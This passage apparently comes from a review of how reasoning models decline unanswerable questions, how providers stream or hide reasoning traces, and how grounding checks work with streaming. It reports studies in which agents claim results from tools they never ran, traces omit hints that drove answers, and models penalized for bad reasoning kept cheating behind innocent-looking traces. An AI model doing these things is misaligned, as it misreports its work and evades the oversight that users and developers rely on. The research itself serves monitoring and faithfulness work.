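Without retrieval, thinking lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 points on average. The fall was significant for 8 of the 13 models, and no model improved significantly. With one search, the average change was only −0.9 points, but individual models moved a long way in both directions. These five show the range:

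| Model | No documents, thinking off | No documents, thinking on | One search, thinking off | One search, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |

Thakur and colleagues then compared replies to the same questions with and without thinking. When the models had no documents, thinking turned 372 admissions of missing knowledge into premise denials, in which the model asserted that the item in question did not exist, and 309 into attempted answers. Only 183 replies changed the other way.

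With one search, thinking still turned more admissions into denials (315) than denials into admissions (133). But it also turned 355 attempted answers into admissions and only 156 admissions into answers, so the two effects nearly canceled out. The correct abstention rate rose by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven. The Qwen3 models may use the trace to check whether the retrieved passages cover the item, but the experiment does not test this.

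Better performance on answerable questions can offset the harm from a lower abstention rate. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, but it attempted 96.0% of the answerable ones, up from 78.7%, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.8% to 69.7%.

Without retrieval, the result depends on whether denials count as abstentions. If they do, thinking raises the average abstention rate by 1.9 points, with significant increases for five models and decreases for three. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that challenges the premise as an abstention, so a shift toward denials cannot explain the drop they found. The two studies therefore measured different failures. R1 Distill and s1.1 more often gave definite answers, while the *Minecraft* models more often rejected the question for reasons they could not support.

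Some traces also never reached an answer. Thakur and colleagues excluded pairs in which either reply used up its 16,000 tokens before answering. Without documents, this removed between 98 and 171 of the 300 pairs for each of the three Qwen3.5 models, so the comparison is weak evidence about those models.

### Interrupting the trace

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unanswerable math problems. The prompt told them to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. For several models, the most common failure was not finishing. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, declined only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 27.8%, and ran out of tokens on 55.3%, for instance by repeatedly reconsidering the meaning of an undefined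 symbol.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models had recognized the flaw. They interrupted failed traces at natural breaks, such as the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens, the model correctly declined at one or more of these points. But a long trace has many such points, so even a model that rarely says "I don't know" may say it at least once.

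The models were also asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and they often explained it correctly. But this request reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct explanation shows that a model can find the flaw when told to look for one, not that it would notice the flaw unprompted.

Better evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model while it works. Liu and colleagues trained one for each model on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the trace, most probes classified more than 80% of the test problems correctly, where chance is 50%. The models therefore carried usable information about the flaw even when they did not decline.

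The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" is stronger than this evidence supports. When interrupted, the models assigned a lower probability to "I don't know" in failed cases than in successful ones. In the failed cases, they may have had only an uncertain indication that something was missing.

Their remedy uses the probe to estimate, at the end of each segment of the trace, the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If this exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a stricter version of the original instruction, which warns that information may be missing and forbids guessing. It also pushes the model to finish early. The table gives the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

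| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, before | After | Answerable problems solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The models also gave the right reason more often. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a correct explanation for 53.2% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%. On a second collection of simpler word problems, the share of unanswerable problems that the five models declined rose by 7 to 30 percentage points.

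The inserted instruction matters more than stopping early. When Liu and colleagues ended the reasoning early without the instruction, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30.3% of the unanswerable problems, up from 16.6% with no intervention. Stopping early saves tokens, but a model that has to answer at once may guess.

The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a probe trained for that model. A developer running an open model can meet both requirements, but a customer using a commercial model over the internet usually cannot.

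### Training on a single problem

Li and Gu wanted the model to decline without a probe or a special prompt. Since their two-sentence instruction already helped, they trained the model to behave as if it had received that instruction. The training uses only the payphone problem and works as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model. The copy receives the instruction and the problem, while the model in training receives only the problem.
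2. Have the model in training write 32 replies, each with a trace and a final answer.
3. Go through each reply token by token. At each position, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible next token, given the text so far.
4. Adjust the model in training to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model has had ten updates. The copy never changes.

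The quantity that training reduces is a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a reply of T tokens, let p_t(v) be the probability that the model in training assigns to token v at position t, and q_t(v) the probability from the copy. The loss for the reply is

L = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log[p_t(v) / q_t(v)],

and training minimizes its average over the replies. Dividing by T keeps the longest traces from dominating.

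Suppose the model has just written that the opening rate is missing, and only two continuations are possible. The model in training gives "assume a rate" a probability of 0.8 and "decline" 0.2, while the copy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. That position contributes 0.8 · log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53 with natural logarithms. Positions where the two models agree contribute zero. For the payphone problem, the average before training was only 0.043 per token, so the models agreed closely over most of the text.

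The model being trained writes the replies itself, so the comparison covers the points where it would start to guess. The method needs neither a correct answer nor a label marking the problem as unanswerable. But Li and Gu chose a problem they knew was unanswerable, which provides the same information as a label.

They tested the result on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, and only the second row uses the instruction during the test.

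| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Training on the payphone problem with the rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

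The last row is the main control. Li and Gu put back the sentence that sets the opening rate at $0.25 a minute, which makes the price $8.00, and repeated the training. The model then declined no more often than before, so the gain did not come simply from ten updates on payphone arithmetic.

In another control, training on an answerable problem about picking apples raised the rate of declining unanswerable questions by 14 points, to 60.9%. Li and Gu treat this as a failure, like the other answerable controls, but a missing premise is evidently not the only thing that can produce an effect.

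The subject of the problem matters less. The share rose to an average of 76.7% on five short prompts without numbers, such as one asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule.

Two other single problems, one about the angles of a triangle and one about bags of gold coins, had almost no effect. Li and Gu suggest that the frozen copy hesitated over these complicated puzzles. A simpler explanation is that both are answerable. If a triangle's other two angles are two and three times the smallest, the largest is 90 degrees. In the coin puzzle, the total after finding 53 coins must be a multiple of 8 above 200, so the smallest possible number beforehand is 208 − 53 = 155. Deleting a sentence does not always make a problem unanswerable. Researchers made many of the test questions the same way, so some of those may be answerable too.

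The payphone problem did better than the other single problems from the training pool. The four unanswerable ones on which the two models disagreed strongly or moderately gave 80–83%, a more cautious estimate of what one example achieves. With the payphone problem, Qwen3-8B improved about as much as the 4B model, from 47.8% to 85.9%. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 64.1%, less than the 69.6% it reached with the instruction alone.

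### From noticing the gap to declining

After training, Qwen3-4B gave an unsupported answer in 4.5% of the cases where its trace had identified a flaw, down from 42.7%. A probe fitted to the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. Li and Gu conclude that training taught the model to act on the gaps it detected but did not change its ability to detect them.

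Their counts mostly support this. After training, the model declined about 158 more questions. Roughly 119 of these came from acting on a flaw it had identified, and the other 40 or so came from identifying flaws more often, 356 times instead of 316. Training therefore also changed what the model wrote in its trace, though this had a smaller effect.

These results require only that a written diagnosis of missing information can predict an unsupported answer, whether or not the trace reflects the process that produces the answer. A developer could have a second model read the trace and withhold the answer if the trace states that essential information is missing.

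The instruction may still be the better choice for many services. Training on the payphone problem raised the share of unanswerable questions declined by 11.3 points relative to the instruction, but lowered accuracy on the answerable ones by 3.2 points. If preventing an unsupported answer is worth as much as keeping a correct one, training is better only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable.

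Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. About 80% of Li and Gu's unanswerable test questions are mathematical, as are all of Liu and colleagues', and neither study gave the models retrieved documents. A missing wiki page, like the one on copper horse armor, is harder to notice than a missing rate in a calculation. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method cannot help when the frozen copy also fails to detect the gap, and they suggest checking against retrieved sources then.

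The *Minecraft* study did use retrieved documents, but its judge saw only the final replies, so the study cannot show whether the models that denied an item's existence had first written that the passages didn't cover it. If they had, training like Li and Gu's might help. Otherwise, the models would first need a better way to recognize that the passages were insufficient.

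## How reasoning steps are streamed to users

Most users of an assistant, like the judge in the *Minecraft* study, see the final reply but not the raw trace behind it. An interface can show four things besides the answer, and they differ in how much they let a user check.

| Display | What it contains | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Everything the model wrote while working | Whether the steps make sense, but not whether they determined the answer |
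| Reasoning summary | A shorter account of the trace by another model | Whether it makes sense, but not whether it matches a hidden trace |
| Progress updates | Short notes on what the model has found and will do next | Each note against the action log, if there is one |
| Action log | Searches run, documents opened and results returned | Whether a search took place and whether its results support the answer |

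Models write the first three, so any of them can describe a search that never happened. The log is more reliable if the software that runs the searches writes it.

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide for developers, includes a sample conversation in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in its reasoning trace that it needs the date first, and a date tool returns 19 April 2026. The model then requests the weather for Hangzhou on 20 April, and the weather tool returns "Cloudy 7~13°C". The reply gives the same forecast and suggests a light jacket. A user with the log of tool calls can check the city, date and temperatures against the reply without relying on the model's account of its own work.

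An answer that matches the log can still be false. The weather tool in this sample is a stand-in that returns the same text for every city. When the user asks about Guangzhou, the model writes in its trace that the result is the same as for Hangzhou, then gives the user the forecast without mentioning the match. Only someone who can see the trace or both log entries would have reason to doubt the forecast.

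### One streamed response, event by event

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* shows how the response to the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" is streamed. As of November 2026, the developer's software sends the question through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The server replies with a series of events, which are small labeled messages.

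1. The first event opens the message, which has no content yet.
2. The next opens a thinking block, the part of the message that holds reasoning.
3. Thinking deltas fill the block. Each delta is a piece of text to add to the previous ones. Here they contain the steps 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and 147 = 7 × 21.
4. A signature delta adds a string of encrypted characters, and the block closes.
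5. A text block opens, text deltas deliver the answer, 21, and this block closes too.
6. The last two events give the reason the model stopped and end the message.

Both kinds of delta contain ordinary text, so the developer's software must use the labels to separate the reasoning from the answer. If it ignores the labels, a discarded guess from the reasoning could appear on screen as part of the answer.

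The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software cannot read it but can send it back with the next request, and must do so when the model has paused to wait for a tool, such as a search. The server then decrypts it so that the model can continue from the full reasoning, whatever text the user saw.

### What the display settings change

The text in the thinking deltas is a summary of the model's reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. Developers can choose among three display settings, but none returns the raw reasoning trace.

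| Setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| "summarized" | Summary | Summary, with nothing to distinguish it from reasoning |
| "omitted" | Empty | Empty |
| "updates" (a test feature) | Empty | Summary |

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models default to "summarized". Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, default to "omitted", so developers receive no reasoning text unless they change the setting. The thinking block still opens, but it contains only an empty delta and the signature, and it closes before the answer begins.

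Anthropic recommends omitting reasoning in applications that do not show it to users, because the server can skip streaming it and start the answer sooner. The model still does all its thinking first, so users may wait longer to see any text than they would with a summary, which would start to appear while the model was working.

Omitting the reasoning does not lower the cost, because developers pay for every reasoning token whether or not they receive any text. In a sample usage record from *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide to the models it hosts, hidden reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86%.

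The third setting suits an assistant that works through many steps. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update before a tool call. In one example, a developer asks why a login test fails after an hour. The model writes that the code never refreshes an expired token and that it will now edit a specific file. The next event is the request to edit that file, so a user can check the stated plan immediately. To check the diagnosis, the user has to find the earlier step that established it.

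The model may skip any of these updates, and it writes fewer at higher effort or during a long series of tool calls. Users receive a summary of the model's note, usually a sentence or two long.

### Practice at OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

OpenAI also withholds the raw trace of its hosted models and provides a summary only if the developer asks for one. It suggests having the model write a short preamble before it reasons further, so that users have something to read sooner. Recent models can label such messages "commentary" and the finished reply "final_answer". OpenAI warns that if a developer's software drops these labels, the system may treat a preamble as the final answer.

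Anyone who downloads and runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, by contrast, has the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises these operators to show end users a summary instead of the trace, with a second model blocking harmful content. The recommended format has separate fields for the raw trace and the summary, so an operator can keep the trace for analysis.

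According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API returns only the final output by default. If a developer turns on thought summaries, the API streams them in pieces, followed by an encrypted signature. It lists these thought steps in order alongside tool calls, so developers can easily build a timeline of reasoning and actions. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google bases the price on the full reasoning.

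DeepSeek streams the raw reasoning trace in one field and the answer in another. An older DeepSeek guide says users may "view, display, and distill" the trace. Distilling it means training another model on it.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared six providers in March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw reasoning traces in both their apps and their APIs, while OpenAI and Google showed summaries in both. The comparison lists Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning, which conflicts with Anthropic's documentation from November.

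### Reasons for and against hiding the trace

OpenAI gives its advice on gpt-oss because a raw trace may contain harmful content or reveal things the operator meant to keep private, such as the model's instructions. Anthropic says it summarizes traces to prevent misuse. Companies also have a commercial motive to withhold raw traces, since a competitor could use them to train its own model. Length is also a problem, because a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

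Hiding the trace may also keep it useful for oversight. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews research suggesting that traces are informative because training has rewarded them for helping the model reach an answer, not for how they look. In one experiment, models penalized for bad reasoning in their traces still cheated but wrote innocent-looking traces. A company whose customers read raw traces has a reason to train its model to make them presentable. If it shows summaries instead, it can clean up what users see without changing the trace.

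The main argument against hiding the trace is that customers lose a way to check the answer. When the trace is hidden, only the provider can have a second model read it and block the answer if it contains a statement that information is missing. Customers have to run this check on the summary, which may omit that statement. They also cannot inspect most of the text they pay for.

OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss largely reconciles these concerns by having the operator keep the raw trace for checking and show the user a filtered summary. This works only if the operator receives the trace. Businesses that build their assistants on hosted models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic don't receive it.

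### How an action log exposes an ungrounded answer

An action log can expose some unsupported answers without access to the reasoning. In *Grounding and Hallucinations*, Moveworks, which makes an assistant for employees, suggests checking whether the assistant called any plugin (its term for tools such as search) and whether the answer has citations. If either is missing, the answer is probably ungrounded, because the assistant is meant to answer from the customer's own documents.

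The first check has to cover the whole conversation. In DeepSeek's weather example, the model answers the second question using the date it looked up for the first, so a log of the second question alone would make the date look unsupported. A search is also unnecessary if the user has already pasted the evidence into the conversation.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often agents report results from tools they never ran. The study covered 13 agents, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025, with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Because the tools were simulated, a program could recompute the correct result and compare it with the agent's steps and answer. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases.

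The control program around the models caused much of this. It ended a task as soon as it found a line beginning "Final Answer:". If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the program accepted the answer and never ran the tool. A developer could prevent this by stopping the model after each tool request and running the tool before the model continues.

Such answers are hard to spot from their wording. On the same 306 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely ran its tools, scored 63.4% under a simple text comparison but 5.6% when the program checked its steps and results. Three people also labeled 100 cases, using only a description of each task as a reference. They disagreed with the program on 18 of the 85 cases it could check, and in eight of those 18 they accepted a plausible result although no tool had run.

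Users could catch another kind of error only if the log showed the agent's exact tool request, rather than just "searched the weather". Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool request after the model had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester, so the tool returned a real result for the wrong city. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

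Showing users the retrieved documents matters as much as showing them the search requests. When GPT-OSS 120B described the Sulfur Cube from a page about the Magma Cube, a log would have shown a search and a relevant-looking document. The user would have seen from the document's title that it was about a different creature.

These checks are harder to automate than the examples suggest. Gurram's automatic monitor made agents abstain when their steps looked suspicious, but this reduced wrong answers no better than abstaining equally often at random. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model had a tool for checking its claims but still made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%). It corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them.

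### Whether the trace reflects what determined the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. One kind gave someone's opinion of the answer, and another put an answer in the question's metadata. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the answer in the hint.

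Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's role. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among hint types, the rate was lowest for appeals to consistency, at 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the grading method. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Having a panel of three language models check the cases without such phrases raised this to 82.6%, while grading by Claude gave 69.7%. For hints based on someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%.

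The methods give different results because a trace can mention a hint without treating it as a reason. For example, a model might write that a professor favors option B and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts the mention, whereas Claude looked for signs that the hint had influenced the answer. Qwen3.5 27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it. But by all three methods, at least 17% of the changed answers came with no acknowledgment of the hint.

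A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognized. A simpler explanation is that long traces tend to restate the question, including the hint, and short answers don't need to. Either way, users who see only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

An incomplete trace can still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where their replies almost always included a certain item. When the researchers inserted text into the trace to steer the models away from that item, the Qwen models included it in less than 15% of replies. DeepSeek-R1 was affected less, including it in 26% or 44% of replies, depending on the inserted text.

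The trace can override retrieved evidence. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, edited passages to support a different answer, for instance by changing the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote a trace from the edited passage. The researchers then restored the original passage and had the model either continue directly from its trace or answer a new request that included the trace and ended with the passage.

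On HotpotQA questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 24.0% of cases when it continued from its reasoning trace, and in 78.0% when given a new request. For two of the three models tested both ways, most of the difference came from the order of the trace and the passage. Letting the model reason again also led it to follow the current passage in most cases, but telling it to verify the trace did not.

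An action log shows only that the model received a document. The document may contain the right answer even though the model stuck to a conclusion it had reached earlier, so a user has to compare the document with the model's answer.

Reading the whole trace does not reliably reveal which steps mattered either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to math problems and counted how often they reached the original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text found such decisive steps more often than a simple baseline,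 but fell well short of the best achievable score.

Errors in a reasoning trace are hard to find even with the right answer available. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to grade analyses of possible security flaws in code. The graders saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B's analyses, their majority verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, less than the 53% they would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across analyses written by three models, they identified only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. The samples are small, but the results suggest that showing users a technical trace is not enough for them to judge the answer.

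### What a summary can lose

A summary leaves out anything the trace left out, and it can leave out more. Li, Ma and colleagues argue, but did not test, that summarizing can remove hedges, backtracking and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

A summary of the reasoning could mislead users, as the physical therapy problem shows. If the summary included only the calculation that six weekly sessions at $125 come to $750, the arithmetic would be correct, but Qwen3-4B's remark that the number of sessions was missing would be left out. A user who saw only that summary would have no reason to doubt the result.

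Even an accurate summary may give the user nothing to check. In an example from OpenAI, a model asked for the capital of France replies in six words. The summary of its reasoning is more than 70 words long, mostly about the tone of the reply. It describes the answer as "a well-known fact" and cites no source.

Researchers could measure the loss with open-weight models, whose raw traces are available. They could take traces that mention a hint or missing information, have another model summarize them, and count how many summaries still include that mention.

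## Declining once an answer has begun to stream

A check on a whole answer can't finish until the model has written it, but streaming shows the user the first words long before then. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds. A developer can make the user wait at least that long for a checked answer, or show text immediately and risk finding out six seconds later that the assistant should have declined.

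### A guarantee that streaming weakened

AI Answers, a module for the website-building software Drupal, answers visitors' questions from a site's own content and cites its sources by number. A program can request the complete answer as JSON, while the module's own web page receives a stream. Drupal's design decision record *0005 No-answer guarantee* explains why the module can guarantee a refusal only when it does not stream.

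An earlier version of the Drupal module searched before it called the language model. If filtering left no sources, it returned a fixed message without calling the model, whether or not responses were being streamed. Drupal's *0001 Run answers through ai_agents; retrieval is the agent's own tool call* describes how the developers moved the search inside an agent's run after losing a component they had relied on. The agent may search several times during a run, so text can reach the visitor before the final number of sources is known.

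The JSON route still returns the fixed message whenever no source remains. The streamed route relies on the model following an instruction, which the developers call the citation contract, to say that sources are lacking rather than answer from outside knowledge. How well this works depends on the model, and even the best model in *EnterpriseRAG* declined less than half the time when evidence was missing.

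The developers considered holding back the entire stream but rejected the idea because visitors would feel the delay and the module could deadlock, or wait forever. A deadlock could occur if the module held the stream until search results arrived, because an agent can answer a follow-up such as "Can you put that more simply?" from the conversation without a new search. The delay is the stronger objection, because the module could avoid the deadlock by waiting for the end of the reply, which comes whether or not the agent searches.

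Drupal's *Architecture* gives a fuller account of the module, in which the gap is slightly narrower. If the agent produces no text, the streamed route also shows the fixed message. Once any text has gone out, the module leaves the answer in place, even with no usable sources, but it does correct the citations. The last event in the stream carries a list of only the sources that the answer cites, along with a revised text that omits any citation numbers the model was never shown. The browser then swaps in this version. The module could use the same step to replace an unsupported answer with the fixed message, but the visitor may already have read the answer.

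For the first question in a conversation, the module runs a search itself before the agent starts. If that search found nothing, the module could still decline before showing any text, though the agent would then make no further searches. On follow-up questions, the agent decides whether to search. It may wrongly decide that the earlier sources cover a new topic and answer without support, while the old source list stays on display. Drupal's *0006 Follow-up freshness is the agent's decision* records this as a known gap that the developers accept. The clean-up at the end of the stream should now remove old sources that the answer does not cite, but not ones that it cites wrongly. The developers thought a new search on every follow-up would use too many resources and suggest a lightweight test for a change of topic instead.

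Even without streaming, the guarantee applies only when the list of sources is empty. If a page about iron horse armor passed the relevance filter, the model could still answer a question about copper.

### Where to put the check

Developers have several alternatives, which differ in how long the user waits and in what the check can promise.

| Design | Wait before the answer appears | What it guarantees | Main failure |
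|---|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence, then generate | Search and check | No answer starts unless the evidence passes | The model can still add unsupported claims |
| Hold back the whole answer | Search, writing and check | Users see only answers that passed | Long wait |
| Show progress while holding back the answer | The same, but the screen is not empty | The same, for the answer itself | Progress notes can give away the unchecked answer |
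| Release one sentence at a time | Search, one sentence and its check | Each sentence passed before it appeared | A late failure leaves half an answer |
| Stream, then withdraw or correct | Search only | Only the final version passed | Users may have read or used the first version |

All these guarantees are only as good as the check.

KBS Labs' *Grounded Reasoning Strategy*, a guide to a chatbot toolkit, describes a system that searches before answering on every substantive turn, even when no search is needed. A language model writes the search queries, and the system retrieves passages before the answer starts to stream. A sufficiency check could therefore run before the first word appears. Retrieval takes 45 milliseconds in a sample record from the guide, and RINSE, the scorer built by Chen and colleagues, took a median of 36.5 milliseconds, so together they would add less than a tenth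 of a second to the time needed to write the queries. Searching on every substantive turn also prevents a deadlock like the one in Drupal's rejected buffer.

By default, though, the KBS Labs system also relies on instructions to the model to make it decline. In another mode, a template prints either the retrieved passages or a fixed line saying it found nothing relevant, without calling a language model. This makes the refusal certain, but the user gets a list of passages instead of a written answer.

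A check on the evidence cannot catch a claim that the model invents afterwards, so the answer itself must also be checked. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and models, can compare replies with source documents. When a reply is streamed, Bifrost collects the whole reply before running this check.

While holding back the answer for review, a developer can show progress with entries from the action log, such as the titles of the documents opened. These are safer than a summary of the reasoning, which could reveal the answer, such as the $750 for physical therapy that Qwen3-4B calculated from an assumed number of sessions.

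By default, Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds back one or more chunks of a streamed reply, applies the developer's policies to them and then releases them, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. AWS says this adds some delay but improves accuracy. One available policy compares the reply with a reference source and the user's question, as described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*.

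Checking an answer in small pieces is difficult because a sentence may make sense only with the ones before it. "It came out in 2008" could be supported for one film and false for another, so a checker should also see the text already released. If a later sentence fails the check, the assistant should say that its sources do not support the rest. Otherwise, the user may mistake the part already shown for a complete answer.

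AWS also has an asynchronous mode, as does Microsoft. Microsoft's *content streaming* guide recommends its asynchronous filter when low delay is critical and the application can remove text it has already displayed. It recommends this filter for internal programming tools and creative writing, and buffering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Buffering also suits an assistant whose users act on its answers, because a dog owner, for example, could give a wrong dose of prednisone before the application removes it from the screen.

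These streaming modes apply to safety filters as well as grounding checks, so a developer has to confirm which checks work with each mode. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* compares replies with source material the developer supplies. In mid-2025, Microsoft's *content filter annotations* listed groundedness labels as available only for streamed replies, and only in four regions.

### Detecting invented names as they appear

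A detector that runs inside the model while it generates text could avoid most of the delay. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities because each has a clear beginning and end in the text, while a claim may not be identifiable until its sentence is complete.

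Their detector is a probe, like the one Liu and colleagues used on reasoning traces, but it scores every token. For token i, it takes the list of numbers h_i from a layer near the end of the model and computes

p_i = σ(w·h_i + b).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest p_i among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

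To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. These labels contain errors, and in a sample of 50 entities they matched a human's labels 84% of the time. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger probe scored 0.90 at separating invented entities from supported ones, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, a slower method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, it caught 72% of invented ones.

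Obeso and colleagues then used the probe to stop answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system halted the model and replied that it didn't know. The shares below are calculated from the attempt rates and accuracies they report for Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21.2% | 54.9% | 23.9% |
| Stopping at 0.5 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 80.9% |

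Stopping prevented 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. The four other models lost between 46% and 71% of their right answers. Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical.

Whether stopping an answer is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Here, stopping prevented about 45 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 12 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If a model got 90 of 100 answers right and the probe stopped the same proportions of right and wrong ones, it would lose 49 right answers to prevent 8 wrong ones. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as a right one does good.

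SimpleQA also avoids much of the streaming problem because its answers are short. In a long answer, an alarm may come after several paragraphs. A display running slightly behind the model could still hide the flagged entity. In a sample of long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, half the entities had no more than 5 tokens and 90% had no more than 13. At 50 tokens a second, a lag of 13 tokens is about a quarter of a second. Obeso and colleagues did not test such a display.

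Their labels also reflect what the web supports, not what the assistant's documents support, so a correct date recalled from training should pass even if no retrieved passage contains it. The method can miss errors that wrongly connect real things. For example, GPT-OSS 120B confused the Sulfur Cube with the Magma Cube. Both creatures existed in *Minecraft*, so a detector of invented names might have missed the error.

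A probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, but that model doesn't have to be the one writing the answer. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on text written by another, the probe's score typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A business that uses a hosted model could therefore pass the text through an open model with a probe, though it would have to run that second model too.

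### False alarms over a whole answer

One false alarm is enough to stop an answer, so a rate that looks small for a single entity can be large for a long reply. Let a be the chance of a false alarm on a supported entity, and n the number of entities in an answer that contains no errors. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate per entity would interrupt about 45% of sound answers that contain 30 entities (1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45). At the 10% rate that Obeso and colleagues used to compare detectors, it would interrupt 96%. To interrupt only 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.17% per entity.

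This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that false alarms are independent. They may cluster in answers about obscure subjects, and if they all fell in the same answers, a rate of 2% per entity would interrupt only 2% of answers. A developer should therefore measure how many sound answers trigger an alarm, which can't be calculated from the rate per entity alone.

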